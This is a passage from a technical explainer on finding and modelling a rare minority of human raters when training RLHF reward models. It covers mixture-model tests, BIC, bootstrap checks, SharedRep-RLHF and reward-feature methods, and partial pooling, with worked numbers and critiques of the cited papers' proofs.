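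A population with one type is a two-type population with a minority share of zero, which is on the boundary of the allowed range because shares can't be negative. If a developer knew both types' preferences in advance, this would be the only difficulty, and it would be easy to correct for. $W$ would be zero half the time and follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom the other half, which lowers the 5% cut-off from 3.84 to 2.71.

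A worse problem is that a type with a share of zero has no effect on the data, so its preferences have no true value. Fitting searches all possible minority preferences and keeps the set that best matches random variation in the sample. $W$ is then the largest of many correlated statistics. Its distribution depends on the model and the true parameters, so no general table of cut-offs exists.

One remedy in the review is to add $c \ln[4\pi(1-\pi)]$ to the log-likelihood, where the developer chooses $c$. This keeps the estimated share away from zero and restores the simple half-and-half distribution. The term is zero when the two shares are equal but lowers the log-likelihood by $3.2c$ when the share is 1%, so it makes a rare type slightly harder to find.

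The more common remedy is to simulate the distribution of $W$. According to *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018), Geoffrey McLachlan proposed this bootstrap test in 1987. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) sets out the steps:

1. Fit models with $k$ and $k+1$ types to the real data and compute $W$.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size from the fitted $k$-type model.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data and compute $W$ again.
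4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated values that are at least as large as the real one.

The developer first tests one type against two, then keeps adding types until the result is no longer significant. The overview warns that the simulated distribution may not be a good approximation. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) proves that bootstrap cut-offs are correct in large samples for a related test that compares one type against any mixture. A significant result in that test shows that raters differ, but not that they fall into two types.

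The bootstrap is slow with large models. At 15 minutes per training run and five rounds of EM, 100 simulated data sets would take about 150 hours, even with only one starting point for each fit. Using so few starting points is risky, because a poor two-type fit to the simulated data makes the simulated $W$ too small, so the real $W$ looks more significant than it is. A technical note for the statistics program Mplus explains how to set the number of starting points for the simulated fits.

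### How BIC treats a rare type

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids significance tests. For a model with $m$ parameters and highest log-likelihood $\ell$, fitted to $N$ raters,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = m \ln N - 2\ell,$$

and the developer picks the model with the lowest value. An extra parameter is therefore worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least $\tfrac12 \ln N$. If every rater answers the same ten comparisons, an extra type adds ten choice probabilities and one share, or 11 parameters. The log-likelihood must rise by $\tfrac{11}{2}\ln N$, which is 38 with 1,000 raters and 51 with 10,000.

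Almost all of that rise must come from the minority raters. Ten of every 1,000 raters are in the minority, so each must contribute 3.8 in a sample of that size, but only 0.5 in a sample of 10,000, which has a hundred of them. In the running example, each minority rater contributes about 3.3 on average, and fitting 11 more parameters to noise adds roughly another 5.5. The expected rise with 1,000 raters is therefore about 38, almost exactly what BIC requires, so a developer would reject this real and sharply opposed minority in about half of such samples. With 10,000 raters, the expected rise is over 330 and the minority passes easily.

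BIC can reject a minority type even in a large sample if its preferences differ less sharply from the majority's. Suppose majority raters pick A with probability 0.7 and minority raters with probability 0.3. Each minority rater then adds only 0.4 to the expected rise, which is about 46 with 10,000 raters, and BIC would reject the type more often than not.

Two related criteria are less strict than the BIC. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) requires a rise of 1 in log-likelihood per added parameter, whatever the sample size, and the sample-size-adjusted BIC replaces $N$ with $(N+2)/24$.

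| Criterion | Rise needed with 1,000 raters | Rise needed with 10,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 11 | 11 |
| Adjusted BIC | 21 | 33 |
| BIC | 38 | 51 |

All three become useless for a rare type when each reward model has many parameters. If each type has its own linear layer with 4,096 weights and there are 10,000 raters, BIC would require the log-likelihood to rise by almost 19,000 to justify adding a type. The hundred minority raters supply 1,000 answers, and predicting them all perfectly would raise the log-likelihood by only about 1,300. Choosing the number of types on validation data, as Chidambaram and colleagues did, avoids counting parameters.

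### Simulations with a known number of types

Most evidence on these criteria comes from latent class analysis, the social-science form of the mixture model. *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007) used simulated samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 people. BIC was the best of the information criteria, and the bootstrap test was very consistent across all the models tested.

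*The Intersection of Sample Size, Number of Indicators, and Class Enumeration* (Morovati, 2014) looked more closely at unequal classes. In one condition, four classes made up 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the population, and each person answered ten yes-or-no questions. The table shows how often each method found four classes in the 500 simulated data sets for each row.

| People | AIC | BIC | Adjusted BIC | Bootstrap test |
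|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 2% | 75% | 65% |
| 500 | 58% | 42% | 97% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With 500 people, BIC selected the correct number of classes in 88% of data sets when the classes were equal in size, but in only 42% when they were unequal. When it was wrong, it always selected too few. AIC's errors were toward too many classes, and its accuracy did not improve with more data. The adjusted Lo-Mendell-Rubin test, a quicker substitute for the bootstrap, was correct in only 43% of data sets with 500 people and unequal classes.

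These results also indicate how much adding a false class can improve the fit through noise alone. With 1,000 people, adding a false fifth class improved the fit by at least the 11 that AIC requires in 46% of data sets, but almost never by the 21 that the adjusted BIC requires. The 5% cut-off for a bootstrap test must therefore lie between 11 and 21. If the cut-off is similar for testing one type against two, the running example's expected rise of 38 would usually pass the bootstrap test, even though it would pass BIC only about half the time.

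Morovati also simulated four classes that differed only in degree, two of them close together, but set the results aside because every method did badly in most samples. Those results are probably a better guide than the ones in the table to a minority that differs only mildly from the majority. With unequal classes, ten questions and 10,000 people, BIC found all four classes in 5% of data sets, adjusted BIC in 65% and the bootstrap test in 96%. With 1,000 people, the bootstrap test found all four in 11%. *Power analysis for the bootstrap likelihood ratio test* likewise finds that the sample size the test needs depends mainly on the distance between classes.

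Other simulations give mixed results. In *Determining the number of classes in latent class regression models*, Luo also found that adjusted BIC and the bootstrap test were the most accurate. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* cites an experiment on a related clustering method in which BIC and similar criteria found the right number of clusters only 42% of the time with 1,000 people. None of these simulations includes a class as small as 1%, so for a type that small, a developer should rely more on the calculation of expected rises than on published success rates.

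When the criteria disagree, as they often do, researchers tend to reject the small class. *Digital-Use/Efficiency Phenotypes Versus Professional Role in Explaining Perceived Digital Benefit*, a 2026 survey of anaesthesia and intensive-care staff, is a typical case. BIC favoured two classes, while adjusted BIC kept improving up to four. The researchers kept three, partly to avoid a class of 14 people, though they repeated their main analysis with two and four. A rule against classes that small would discard all ten minority raters in a sample of 1,000.

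### How a false type can pass

A type that passes BIC or the bootstrap test shows that one-type models are wrong, but they may be wrong for reasons unrelated to a minority's values.

Continuous variation among raters is the most common cause of a small type that isn't real. Suppose no types exist and raters differ only in how often they pick the popular response. Each rater's chance of picking it is 0.85 minus an amount drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. If each rater answers three such comparisons, the data depend only on the mean, variance and third moment of these chances. Two types can match all three exactly, one with about 85% of raters and a chance of about 0.82, the other with about 15% and a chance of about 0.68. No test on three answers per rater can therefore distinguish this population from one with a real 15% minority.

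More answers per rater help, but selecting by BIC will still add types that don't exist. If preferences varied smoothly across 10,000 raters, with a spread as wide as that of the divided majority described earlier, adding a type would raise the log-likelihood by roughly 300, six times what BIC requires.

Careless raters can also form a type. If 300 of 10,000 raters answer ten comparisons at random, BIC will usually favor a second type. This type can be recognized by its fitted choice probabilities, which will be close to 0.5. Raters who always click the left-hand response are harder to spot if everyone sees the responses in the same order, because they then agree with one another on every comparison.

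A reward model that omits something that affects preferences can also make one rater type look like two. Suppose all raters prefer short answers to factual questions but long stories when they ask for fiction, and the reward model scores length the same way for every prompt. If raters write their own prompts and 1% of them mostly ask for stories, the fitted model may show a minority who prefer long answers. This minority would disappear if all raters judged the same comparisons.

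However, errors in the model don't always create types. *Class Enumeration and Parameter Recovery of Growth Mixture Modeling* simulated two groups of people whose scores changed over time in the same way on average, but for whom the questionnaire worked differently. BIC almost always chose one class when the model ignored this difference, although the researchers had expected two. In one condition, adjusted BIC chose one class in 97% of data sets with 1,000 people but only 28% of those with 100. With 100 people, adjusted BIC favors adding a class if the log-likelihood rises by just 0.7 per extra parameter, which is less than AIC requires, so it is a poor choice for small samples.

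### Checks on a small type

A developer can find out what a small type consists of by giving its suspected members new questions. In the running example, with ten comparisons per rater, selecting everyone who gave the minority's answer at least seven times yields about 97 people, 88 of whom are real minority raters. The table shows how different kinds of rater would answer new comparisons, repeated comparisons with the two responses' positions swapped, and a control question that compares an ordinary response with gibberish.

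| Who the suspected raters are | Chance of picking A on new comparisons | Contradict themselves on repeats | Choose the gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed minority | 0.2 | 32% | Rarely |
| Majority raters picked out by chance | 0.8 | 32% | Rarely |
| People who answer at random | 0.5 | 50% | Half the time |
| People who always click on the left | 0.5 | 100% | Half the time |
| People who thought they should pick the worse response | 0.2 | 32% | Nearly always |

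New comparisons are the most useful of the three. The group passes if its members pick A about 25% of the time, as expected if nine of the 97 are majority raters, and fails if they pick it about 50% or 80% of the time. Five new comparisons per person would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which should be small enough to distinguish these rates. The developer has to look at this group separately because a correct minority model improves the average loss over all raters by only 0.008.

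Repeats can't determine any one rater's type, as the earlier calculations showed, but they work well for testing the group as a whole. Two repeats from each of the 97 people would estimate the group's contradiction rate to within about seven percentage points. The group passes if its rate is close to the majority's 32% and fails if it is near 50% or above.

The developer can check whether the type is an accident of the sample by dividing the raters into two halves at random and fitting two types to each half separately. With 5,000 raters in each half, both fits should find a type with a share near 1%, and their estimates of that type's chance of picking A should agree to within about 0.2 on nearly every comparison. If one fit finds the minority and the other splits the majority instead, the type fails the test. With 1,000 raters in total, each half would have about five minority raters, so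 a failure would be only weak evidence against the type. A pass doesn't rule out that the type consists of careless raters, since they will turn up in both halves.

Running the algorithm from different starting points tests whether it has found the best fit. Morovati required at least two starts to reach the highest log-likelihood, and a developer should also require those starts to put the same raters in the small type. Morovati used 100 random starts, which is too few for a type that makes up 1% of raters. If each start builds the second type from one random rater, a developer needs 473 starts for a 95% chance that at least two begin from a minority rater. Failing to meet these requirements with 100 starts is therefore weak evidence against the type.

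People who misread the instructions would pass every statistical check so far, because they consistently choose the opposite of what the majority chooses. The control question or an interview would catch them. The interviewer should also see some majority raters, without knowing which group each person belongs to. The type fails if its members share no reason for their choices. It passes if most of them describe the same preference without prompting and that preference predicts their choices on comparisons written to test it.

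### Types as convenient fictions

A group can pass all these checks without being a distinct type, since people at the far end of a continuous range would also answer consistently and give good reasons. Masyn (2013), in *Latent Class Analysis and Finite Mixture Modeling*, notes that the usual interpretation of latent classes assumes that distinct, internally uniform groups cause the differences between people. Critics of that assumption see the classes as a convenient way to divide continuous variation. On this view, larger samples yield more types only because they allow finer divisions.

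The main alternative is the random-coefficient logit, or mixed logit, in which raters' weights $\beta$ on the features of responses follow a continuous distribution $f$. The probability of all of rater $i$'s choices is

$$\int \prod_j \sigma(\beta^\top x_{ij})\, f(\beta)\, d\beta,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the preferred response's features minus the other's. Researchers often assume that $f$ is a normal distribution.

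Continuous models describe mild differences with few parameters, but a normal distribution can hide a rare type completely. In the running example, the reward gap between A and B has a mean of 1.36 and a variance of 0.076. A normal distribution with that mean and variance implies that fewer than one rater in a million would prefer B, but one in a hundred does.

With enough answers per rater, the data can show whether distinct types or a smooth population describes the raters better. The table gives the expected number of raters, out of 10,000, who pick B a given number of times in ten comparisons. In the smooth population, which has no types, raters' chances of picking B follow a single-peaked beta distribution with the same mean and variance as in the running example.

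| Times B chosen | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and 1% minority | 873 | 264 | 63 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 11 |
| Smooth population | 988 | 386 | 116 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The minority produces a small second peak around eight, while the smooth population tails off. When the minority is real, a smooth model raises the log-likelihood by about 80 and the two-type model raises it by 327, so BIC correctly favours two types.

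BIC would usually favour the smooth model over the two-type model for the milder minority with chances of 0.7 and 0.3, even though the types are real. That population has no second hump, since the number of raters falls steadily from 384 with six B answers to 3 with ten. The two-type model raises the log-likelihood by about 46 but incurs a penalty of 51. The smooth model raises it by about 12 with a penalty of 5, because it needs only one extra parameter. A better BIC for a continuous model is weak evidence against a small type unless the types would be far enough apart to leave a visible gap.

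If the small cluster is one end of a range of preferences rather than a distinct type, its raters' preferences are still real. But the cluster's size depends on where the developer sets the cutoff, and a reward model fitted to it describes an average that suits some members better than others. A more stable figure to report is the number of raters whose held-out choices the majority's reward model predicts worse than chance, which has the same meaning whether or not types exist.

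## Estimating a rare type with help from the majority's data

A developer who can identify the minority raters may still have too few of their comparisons to fit a separate reward model for them. But the minority and majority usually share some preferences, since most people want correct answers and clear writing. The developer can therefore use everyone's comparisons to learn which features of a response matter, then use the minority's comparisons to learn only how much weight the minority gives each feature.

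This could greatly reduce the number of minority answers needed. By the earlier rule of 246 minority answers per feature, a minority reward model with 4,096 features needs about a million. Using everyone's data to reduce those features to four would lower the requirement to 984, which the 100 minority raters in the running example could supply by answering ten comparisons each. If the minority's values are exactly opposite to the majority's, the model needs only one feature, the majority's reward, with a weight of −1.

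### The SharedRep-RLHF model

Mukherjee and colleagues apply this idea to groups of raters in SharedRep-RLHF. They start from a list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, that a frozen language model computes for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Group $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u.$$

All groups share the matrix $B$, which has $d$ rows and $K$ columns. Each column is a direction in feature space that might represent a trait such as brevity. The $K$ numbers in $w_u$ are the group's weights on these directions, and they must be non-negative and add up to 1. In the network, $B$ is an extra linear layer followed by one output neuron per group.

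The developer fits $B$ and all the weights together, by minimising the usual loss over all $N$ comparisons:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\Big(\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^\top B\, w_{u(i)}\Big),$$

where $u(i)$ is the group of the rater who answered comparison $i$. The developer must therefore know each rater's group. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using MaxMin-RLHF's clustering when the groups are unknown, but that method's hard assignment fills a rare type's cluster with majority raters.

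With only two groups, the factorization doesn't reduce the number of parameters if $K$ is at least 2. One column of $B$ can hold the majority's $d$ weights and another can hold the minority's, so the model can express any pair of reward functions that two separate models could. A complete fit would then give each group the same reward model as fitting it alone. The majority's comparisons determine only the product $B w_{\text{maj}}$, a single direction, so the rest of $B$ has to be estimated from the minority's data. Sharing reduces the number of parameters only when there are more groups than columns.

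### Bounds in the group's data and in everyone's

Mukherjee and colleagues compare two bounds on the error in a group's reward weights. If the developer fits group $u$ separately, using its own $N_u$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta_u - \theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u + \lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N_u} + \lambda B_{\max}^2}.$$

For the shared model, they state that every group satisfies

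$$\|\hat B \hat w_u - B w_u\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C'\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N} + \lambda B_{\max}^2}.$$

$C$ and $C'$ are constants, $B_{\max}$ limits the size of the weights, $\gamma$ shrinks as the allowed rewards grow, and $\lambda$ is a small constant, later set to $1/N$. The norms measure errors along the directions that the comparisons cover, using the group's own comparisons in the first bound and everyone's in the second. The important change is that $N$ replaces $N_u$. With 100 minority comparisons out of 10,000, the second bound would be about ten times smaller than the first, ignoring the differences in constants and norms.

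The second bound can't be right as stated. Suppose the minority supplies no comparisons, so $N_u = 0$. Its weights $w_u$ then appear nowhere in the loss, so every choice of them fits equally well. Yet the bound doesn't change, and with enough majority data it would guarantee a nearly perfect minority reward model. At least the minority's $K$ weights must be estimated from minority data.

The proof makes a mistake when it combines the groups. Each group has its own error vector, but one step treats them all as the same vector, so the majority's comparisons appear to bound the minority's error too. Without that step, the proof bounds only the average error over all comparisons, and a 1% minority could have a large error without changing that average much.

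A bound with more plausible behaviour would have one term for the shared matrix and one for the group's weights:

$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{dK}{N} + \frac{K}{N_u},$$

up to constants, and only if there are enough different groups to determine $B$. With ten answers from each of 10,000 raters, 4,096 features and $K = 4$, the two terms are 0.164 and 0.004. Fitting the minority alone would give $d/N_u = 4.1$, about 24 times as much. Sharing could therefore still help a great deal, even though the minority's own data can't drop out of the formula.

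The sample-complexity theorem concerns the language model trained on these rewards, which aims to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, it is enough to have

$$N = \max\left\{N_{\text{MaxMin}},\; O\!\left(\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]\big\|^2_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\right)\right\}$$

comparisons, where the expectation is over the ideal model's responses. The second term is the usual cost of precision. $N_{\text{MaxMin}}$ is the cost of finding out which group is worst off. It grows roughly as

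$$\left(\frac{\ln|\mathcal{Y}| + 2}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^4,$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. To define $\Delta_{\min}$, Mukherjee and colleagues consider the language model that RLHF would produce for each group alone, and measure how random its responses are by their entropy. $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference in entropy between the worst-off group and any other. Halving it multiplies the requirement by about 16.

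This part of the theorem depends on a false lemma, that the worst-off group always has the highest entropy. Suppose there are two possible responses and the original model gives them equally often. Group 1 gives both a reward of 10, and group 2 gives them rewards of 0 and 1. Group 2 is worse off whatever the language model does, but group 1 has the higher entropy because it has no preference between the responses. The theorem also counts everyone's comparisons together, so its requirement would be the same if none came from the minority.

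Another theorem guarantees that the shared model beats separate fitting by a certain margin, assuming that every allowed $B$ produces a reward gap on some prompt. This assumption fails because an all-zero $B$ is allowed and produces no gap. The case for SharedRep-RLHF therefore depends on its experiments.

### Experiments with a 1% minority

Mukherjee and colleagues simulated two groups and gave both methods the group label for each choice. A program chose whichever response scored higher for the group, so no choices were random. In the first task, a small language model continued IMDb film reviews. The majority wanted short continuations, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. The second task used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The majority's score was 80% brevity and 20% correctness, and the minority's was 80% "Socratic" step-by-step explanation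 and 20% correctness.

The table shows the average minority score of the trained language model's responses. MaxMin is MaxMin-RLHF with a separate reward model for each group.

| Minority share | IMDb, MaxMin | IMDb, SharedRep | GSM8K, MaxMin | GSM8K, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
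| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better at every share on IMDb. On GSM8K it did better at shares of 1% to 10% and worse at 15% and 20%.

Most of the minority's IMDb gain at a 1% share came from brevity, which both groups wanted. The majority's score measures brevity alone, and it rose from 0.445 to 0.693. Since brevity makes up 30% of the minority's score, this increase accounts for 0.074 of the minority's 0.097 gain. The average sentiment implied by these figures rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. At a 20% share, it was lower with SharedRep-RLHF, at 0.71 compared with 0.74. The experiment therefore provides much better evidence that the method learns the shared preference than that it learns the minority's distinctive one.

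The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because SharedRep-RLHF's minority score fell as the minority supplied more data, and MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one. This suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

Both tasks had two groups, with $K = 2$ on IMDb and $K = 16$ on GSM8K. If the underlying network stayed frozen, as the paper describes, the two methods would have produced identical fits when trained to convergence. The differences probably arose because training stopped before then. The majority supplies nearly all the updates to the shared layer, so after a few passes through the data the minority's reward model may still closely resemble the majority's. This would help with brevity and do little for sentiment, which roughly matches the results.

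A third experiment used 10,000 prompts from HH. The majority's score weighted harmlessness at 70% and helpfulness at 30%, and the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, or about 100 comparisons, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 (reported margin 0.024) to 0.017, a small gain given that margin. The majority's average score fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

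### Reward features learned from individual raters

A developer can share features without dividing raters into groups at all. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give every rater $h$ their own weights:

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi_\theta(x,y)^\top w_h.$$

The developer first uses linked data to fit the feature network $\phi_\theta$ together with a weight vector for each rater. The developer then freezes the features and fits only a new rater's weights, which is ordinary logistic regression with a few dozen unknowns or fewer. The weights can be negative, so the model can represent a new rater who dislikes what all the original raters liked.

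Barreto and colleagues describe two closely related methods from 2025. PReF uses the same model, but starts training more stably and picks the most informative comparisons for each new rater. LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, as SharedRep-RLHF does. This seriously limits how well it can represent an opposed minority, since no mixture of rewards that all favour long answers will favour short ones.

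Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the loss measured on the training raters can be from the loss over the whole population. With $m$ raters who each answer $n$ comparisons, it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

for a given model and large $m$. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss from one comparison to another for the same rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first, so for a fixed budget the bound is smallest with one comparison from each of as many raters as possible. That would be bad advice for finding a rare type, because single answers can't reveal anyone's weights. The bound also concerns the population's average loss, to which a 1% minority contributes very little.

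In the main experiment, 60 simulated raters labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public data set with about 61,000 training examples. Each rater either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or proportion of adjectives, with a 0.7 probability of liking it. The model had to learn its own 32 features from the raters' choices and then adapt to 500 new raters.

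| Comparisons from each new rater | Accuracy for new raters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.589 |
| 10 | 0.705 |
| 30 | 0.766 |
| 50 | 0.777 |
| 90 | 0.790 |

A single reward model for everyone scored 0.626. Adapting to a new rater did worse than this with five or fewer comparisons and clearly better with ten. The median PRISM rater gave enough comparisons for adaptation to help, but the average LM Arena user did not.

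These results are encouraging for raters whose individual preferences are common but whose combination of preferences is rare. Only about 0.4% of the simulated population dislikes nine or more of the 13 features, but about 30% dislikes any given one. The model can therefore learn every feature from common disagreements and then combine them in an unusual way for the rare rater. However, only about two of the 500 test raters would be this unusual, so the average accuracy barely reflects how well the method served them. The experiment also included no feature that mattered to only a few people.

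In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as raters. They trained on all but one of these models, then adapted to the remaining one using 50 comparisons. Their method matched or beat a single reward model in most cases. But they had first removed every comparison on which two or fewer of the eight or ten models disagreed with the majority, and those are the comparisons on which a small minority would stand out.

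### Adapting from examples in the input

A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can also adapt to a new rater without further training, through in-context learning. It takes some of the rater's comparisons as input and predicts which option the rater would choose in a new one. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment, two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given ten of a rater's comparisons. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer specifically for this task, on comparisons from many rater types.

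Their theory covers a simplified transformer with one layer. Let $x_j$ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $j$, and let $z_j$ be +1 or −1 depending on which response the rater chose. After seeing $M$ comparisons, the transformer predicts the choice on a new comparison with feature difference $x$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M z_j x_j\Big)^{\!\top} U x\Big),$$

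where $U$ is a matrix learned in training. For a type with reward weights $\theta$, the average in brackets approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac12 x^\top\theta)\,x\big].$$

The correct prediction is $\sigma(\theta^\top x)$, so the transformer would need $U^\top\mu(\theta) = \theta$ for every type. But $\mu$ is a nonlinear function of $\theta$, and one matrix generally can't invert it for all types at once. Sun and colleagues therefore prove that this transformer's predictions can stay wrong for some types, however many comparisons it is given.

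They overstate the result by calling it a fundamental limit on learning from two-way choices. The limit comes from the one-layer transformer, since logistic regression could recover $\theta$ from the same comparisons if they were varied enough.

The proposed remedy is to add response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The method uses a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. In the version used here, the average choice divided by the average response time equals twice the reward gap, so the transformer receives a signal linear in $\theta$.

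On simulated data, a small language model (GPT-2) trained on choices alone predicted 92.5% of choices for types like those in training but only 69.4% for types unlike them. With response times added, it predicted 90.5% and 87.5%. The fall to 69.4% is a concern for rare types because they are more likely than common ones to be missing from the training data.

Sun and colleagues also used real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of food lotteries. They treated a few participants as a new type and trained on the others.

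| Comparisons from the new type | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.581 | 0.605 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.705 |

Response times helped most with 16 comparisons. They may help less when raters compare language models' responses, because the time a rater takes also depends on how much there is to read. In the theory, the developer averages the answers and times of several raters of the same type on each comparison. With a 1% minority, getting ten minority answers to one comparison takes about 1,000 raters, unless the developer already knows which raters are in the minority.

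### Partial pooling and its cost

A developer can also use the majority's data to estimate the minority's preferences by assuming that the two groups' preferences are probably similar. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between fitting each group separately and pooling all the data. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each group's preferences come from a common prior distribution, and the group's own data move its estimate away from the centre of that distribution.

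For one comparison, suppose that the prior for a group's chance of picking A is a beta distribution with mean $p_0$, and that it counts as much as $n_0$ labels. If a share $\hat p$ of the group's $n$ labels favour A, the estimate is

$$\frac{n_0\, p_0 + n\,\hat p}{n_0 + n}.$$

The estimate is always between the group's own rate and the prior mean, so the method shrinks each group's rate towards the average. The table uses the running example's pooled chance of 0.794 as the prior mean, gives the prior the weight of 50 labels, and assumes that 20% of minority labels favour A.

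| Minority labels | Estimated chance of picking A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 246 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 |

With 20 labels, the model still estimates that the minority shares the majority's preference, even though 16 of them favour B. The estimate takes 544 labels to come within 0.05 of the true value. Without the prior, 246 labels would give that precision with 95% confidence.

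Shrinkage works much better when the groups are similar. If the minority's true chance of picking A were 0.75, the typical error with 20 labels would be 0.04 with this prior and 0.10 without it. With 20 labels, the prior reduces the typical error only if the minority's true chance is above about 0.65. Partial pooling reduces error for minorities who differ a little from the majority but increases it for those who differ a lot.

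This prior practically rules out an opposed minority. A beta distribution with a mean of 0.794 and a weight of 50 labels has a standard deviation of 0.057, so a group with a true chance of 0.2 would be more than ten standard deviations from the mean. The developer can fix this with a prior that gives, for example, a 99% chance to the same beta distribution and a 1% chance to a uniform distribution, under which any preference is equally likely. Four A's in 20 labels are about 17,000 times more probable under the uniform distribution than under the beta distribution, so the estimate falls from 0.62 to 0.23. A minority with 15 A's in 20 would still get almost the full benefit of shrinkage.

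Another fix is to use many comparisons at once. If the minority gives 20 labels on each of 50 comparisons and sides with the majority only 20% of the time, those 1,000 labels are strong evidence that the minority tends to prefer the opposite of what the majority prefers. The developer can then centre the prior for each new comparison on the opposite of the majority's preference. This is the reward-feature model again, with the majority's reward as the only feature and a negative weight.

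The same choice arises with neural reward models. Starting the minority's model from the majority's and training it briefly, or penalising it for moving away, also shrinks it towards the majority's. A useful check is whether the resulting model ever disagrees with the majority's.

### Preferences missing from the majority's data

Borrowing from the majority's data fails when the minority cares about something that doesn't affect the majority's choices. Suppose that some raters use screen readers and strongly prefer responses without tables, while nobody else minds either way. The majority's choices contain no information about tables, so training on them may produce features that don't encode whether a response has a table. If the minority cares about nothing else, no weights on those features will predict its choices better than a coin flip, however many minority labels the developer collects.

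The same thing can happen if the majority raters do care, but all care equally. If they all like tables and accurate answers in the same proportions, the model can combine the two into one feature, and no weight on that feature will describe someone who likes accuracy but dislikes tables.

Including the minority in the training data doesn't necessarily help. Learning a new feature that reduced a 1% minority's average loss from 0.693, the loss from coin flips, to 0.500 would improve the overall average by only 0.002. If the number of features is limited, the model will probably learn features that capture differences within the majority instead.

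Barreto and colleagues trained a single reward model on everyone's choices without regard to who answered, then froze its 1,024 features and fitted new weights to each new rater. With ten comparisons per rater, accuracy was 0.629, compared with 0.626 without adaptation. They conclude that features learned this way don't capture the differences between raters. That is plausible, but ten comparisons are very few for fitting 1,024 weights, and their own model had only 32 to fit.

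A developer can check for a missing feature by comparing the model's accuracy with how often minority raters agree with one another. If two minority raters answer the same comparison, and each independently picks A with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Always predicting the more likely choice would be correct with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is at least as high. A good minority model's accuracy should therefore at least match the average agreement rate. In the running example, two minority raters agree 68% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%.

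For the check, each of the 100 minority raters could answer ten comparisons from a set of 100, so that every comparison gets ten minority answers. The developer fits the minority's weights on half of the comparisons and tests them on the other half. If the shared features are unrelated to the minority's preference, accuracy will be about 50%, clearly below 68%, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

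Low accuracy could also mean that the developer has too few labels to estimate the weights. To find out, the developer can refit the weights using half as many labels. If accuracy stays about the same, and well below the agreement rate, a missing feature is the more likely explanation. The check can only find missing features that vary in the chosen comparisons. For example, if none of the responses contain tables, the check can't show whether raters care about tables.

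For a single rater, the developer can use repeated questions in the same way. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters never contradict themselves, so a model with the right features could predict nearly all their choices. Accuracy rose only from 0.777 to 0.790 as the number of comparisons increased from 50 to 90, which suggests that the 32 learned features leave out part of what these raters want.

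If a feature is missing, the easiest remedy is to ask minority raters to explain their choices, then add a feature that measures what they describe. Barreto and colleagues note that their model can easily include handcrafted features. Counting the tables in a response, for example, is simple, and estimating one more weight takes about 246 more minority answers. If the raters can't explain their preference, the developer has to find the feature among all 4,096 of the language model's features, which again requires about a million minority answers.

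## What to do when the rare type cannot be recovered

A developer who has too few minority answers, or can't tell which answers came from the minority, can't fit a reliable reward model for the minority. They can still estimate some properties of the whole population, such as how much raters disagree about a response or which of two responses has the higher average reward. They can also train the language model to account for uncertainty about what the minority wants. Most of these methods work much better when the groups that disagree are large.

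### Giving each response a range of scores

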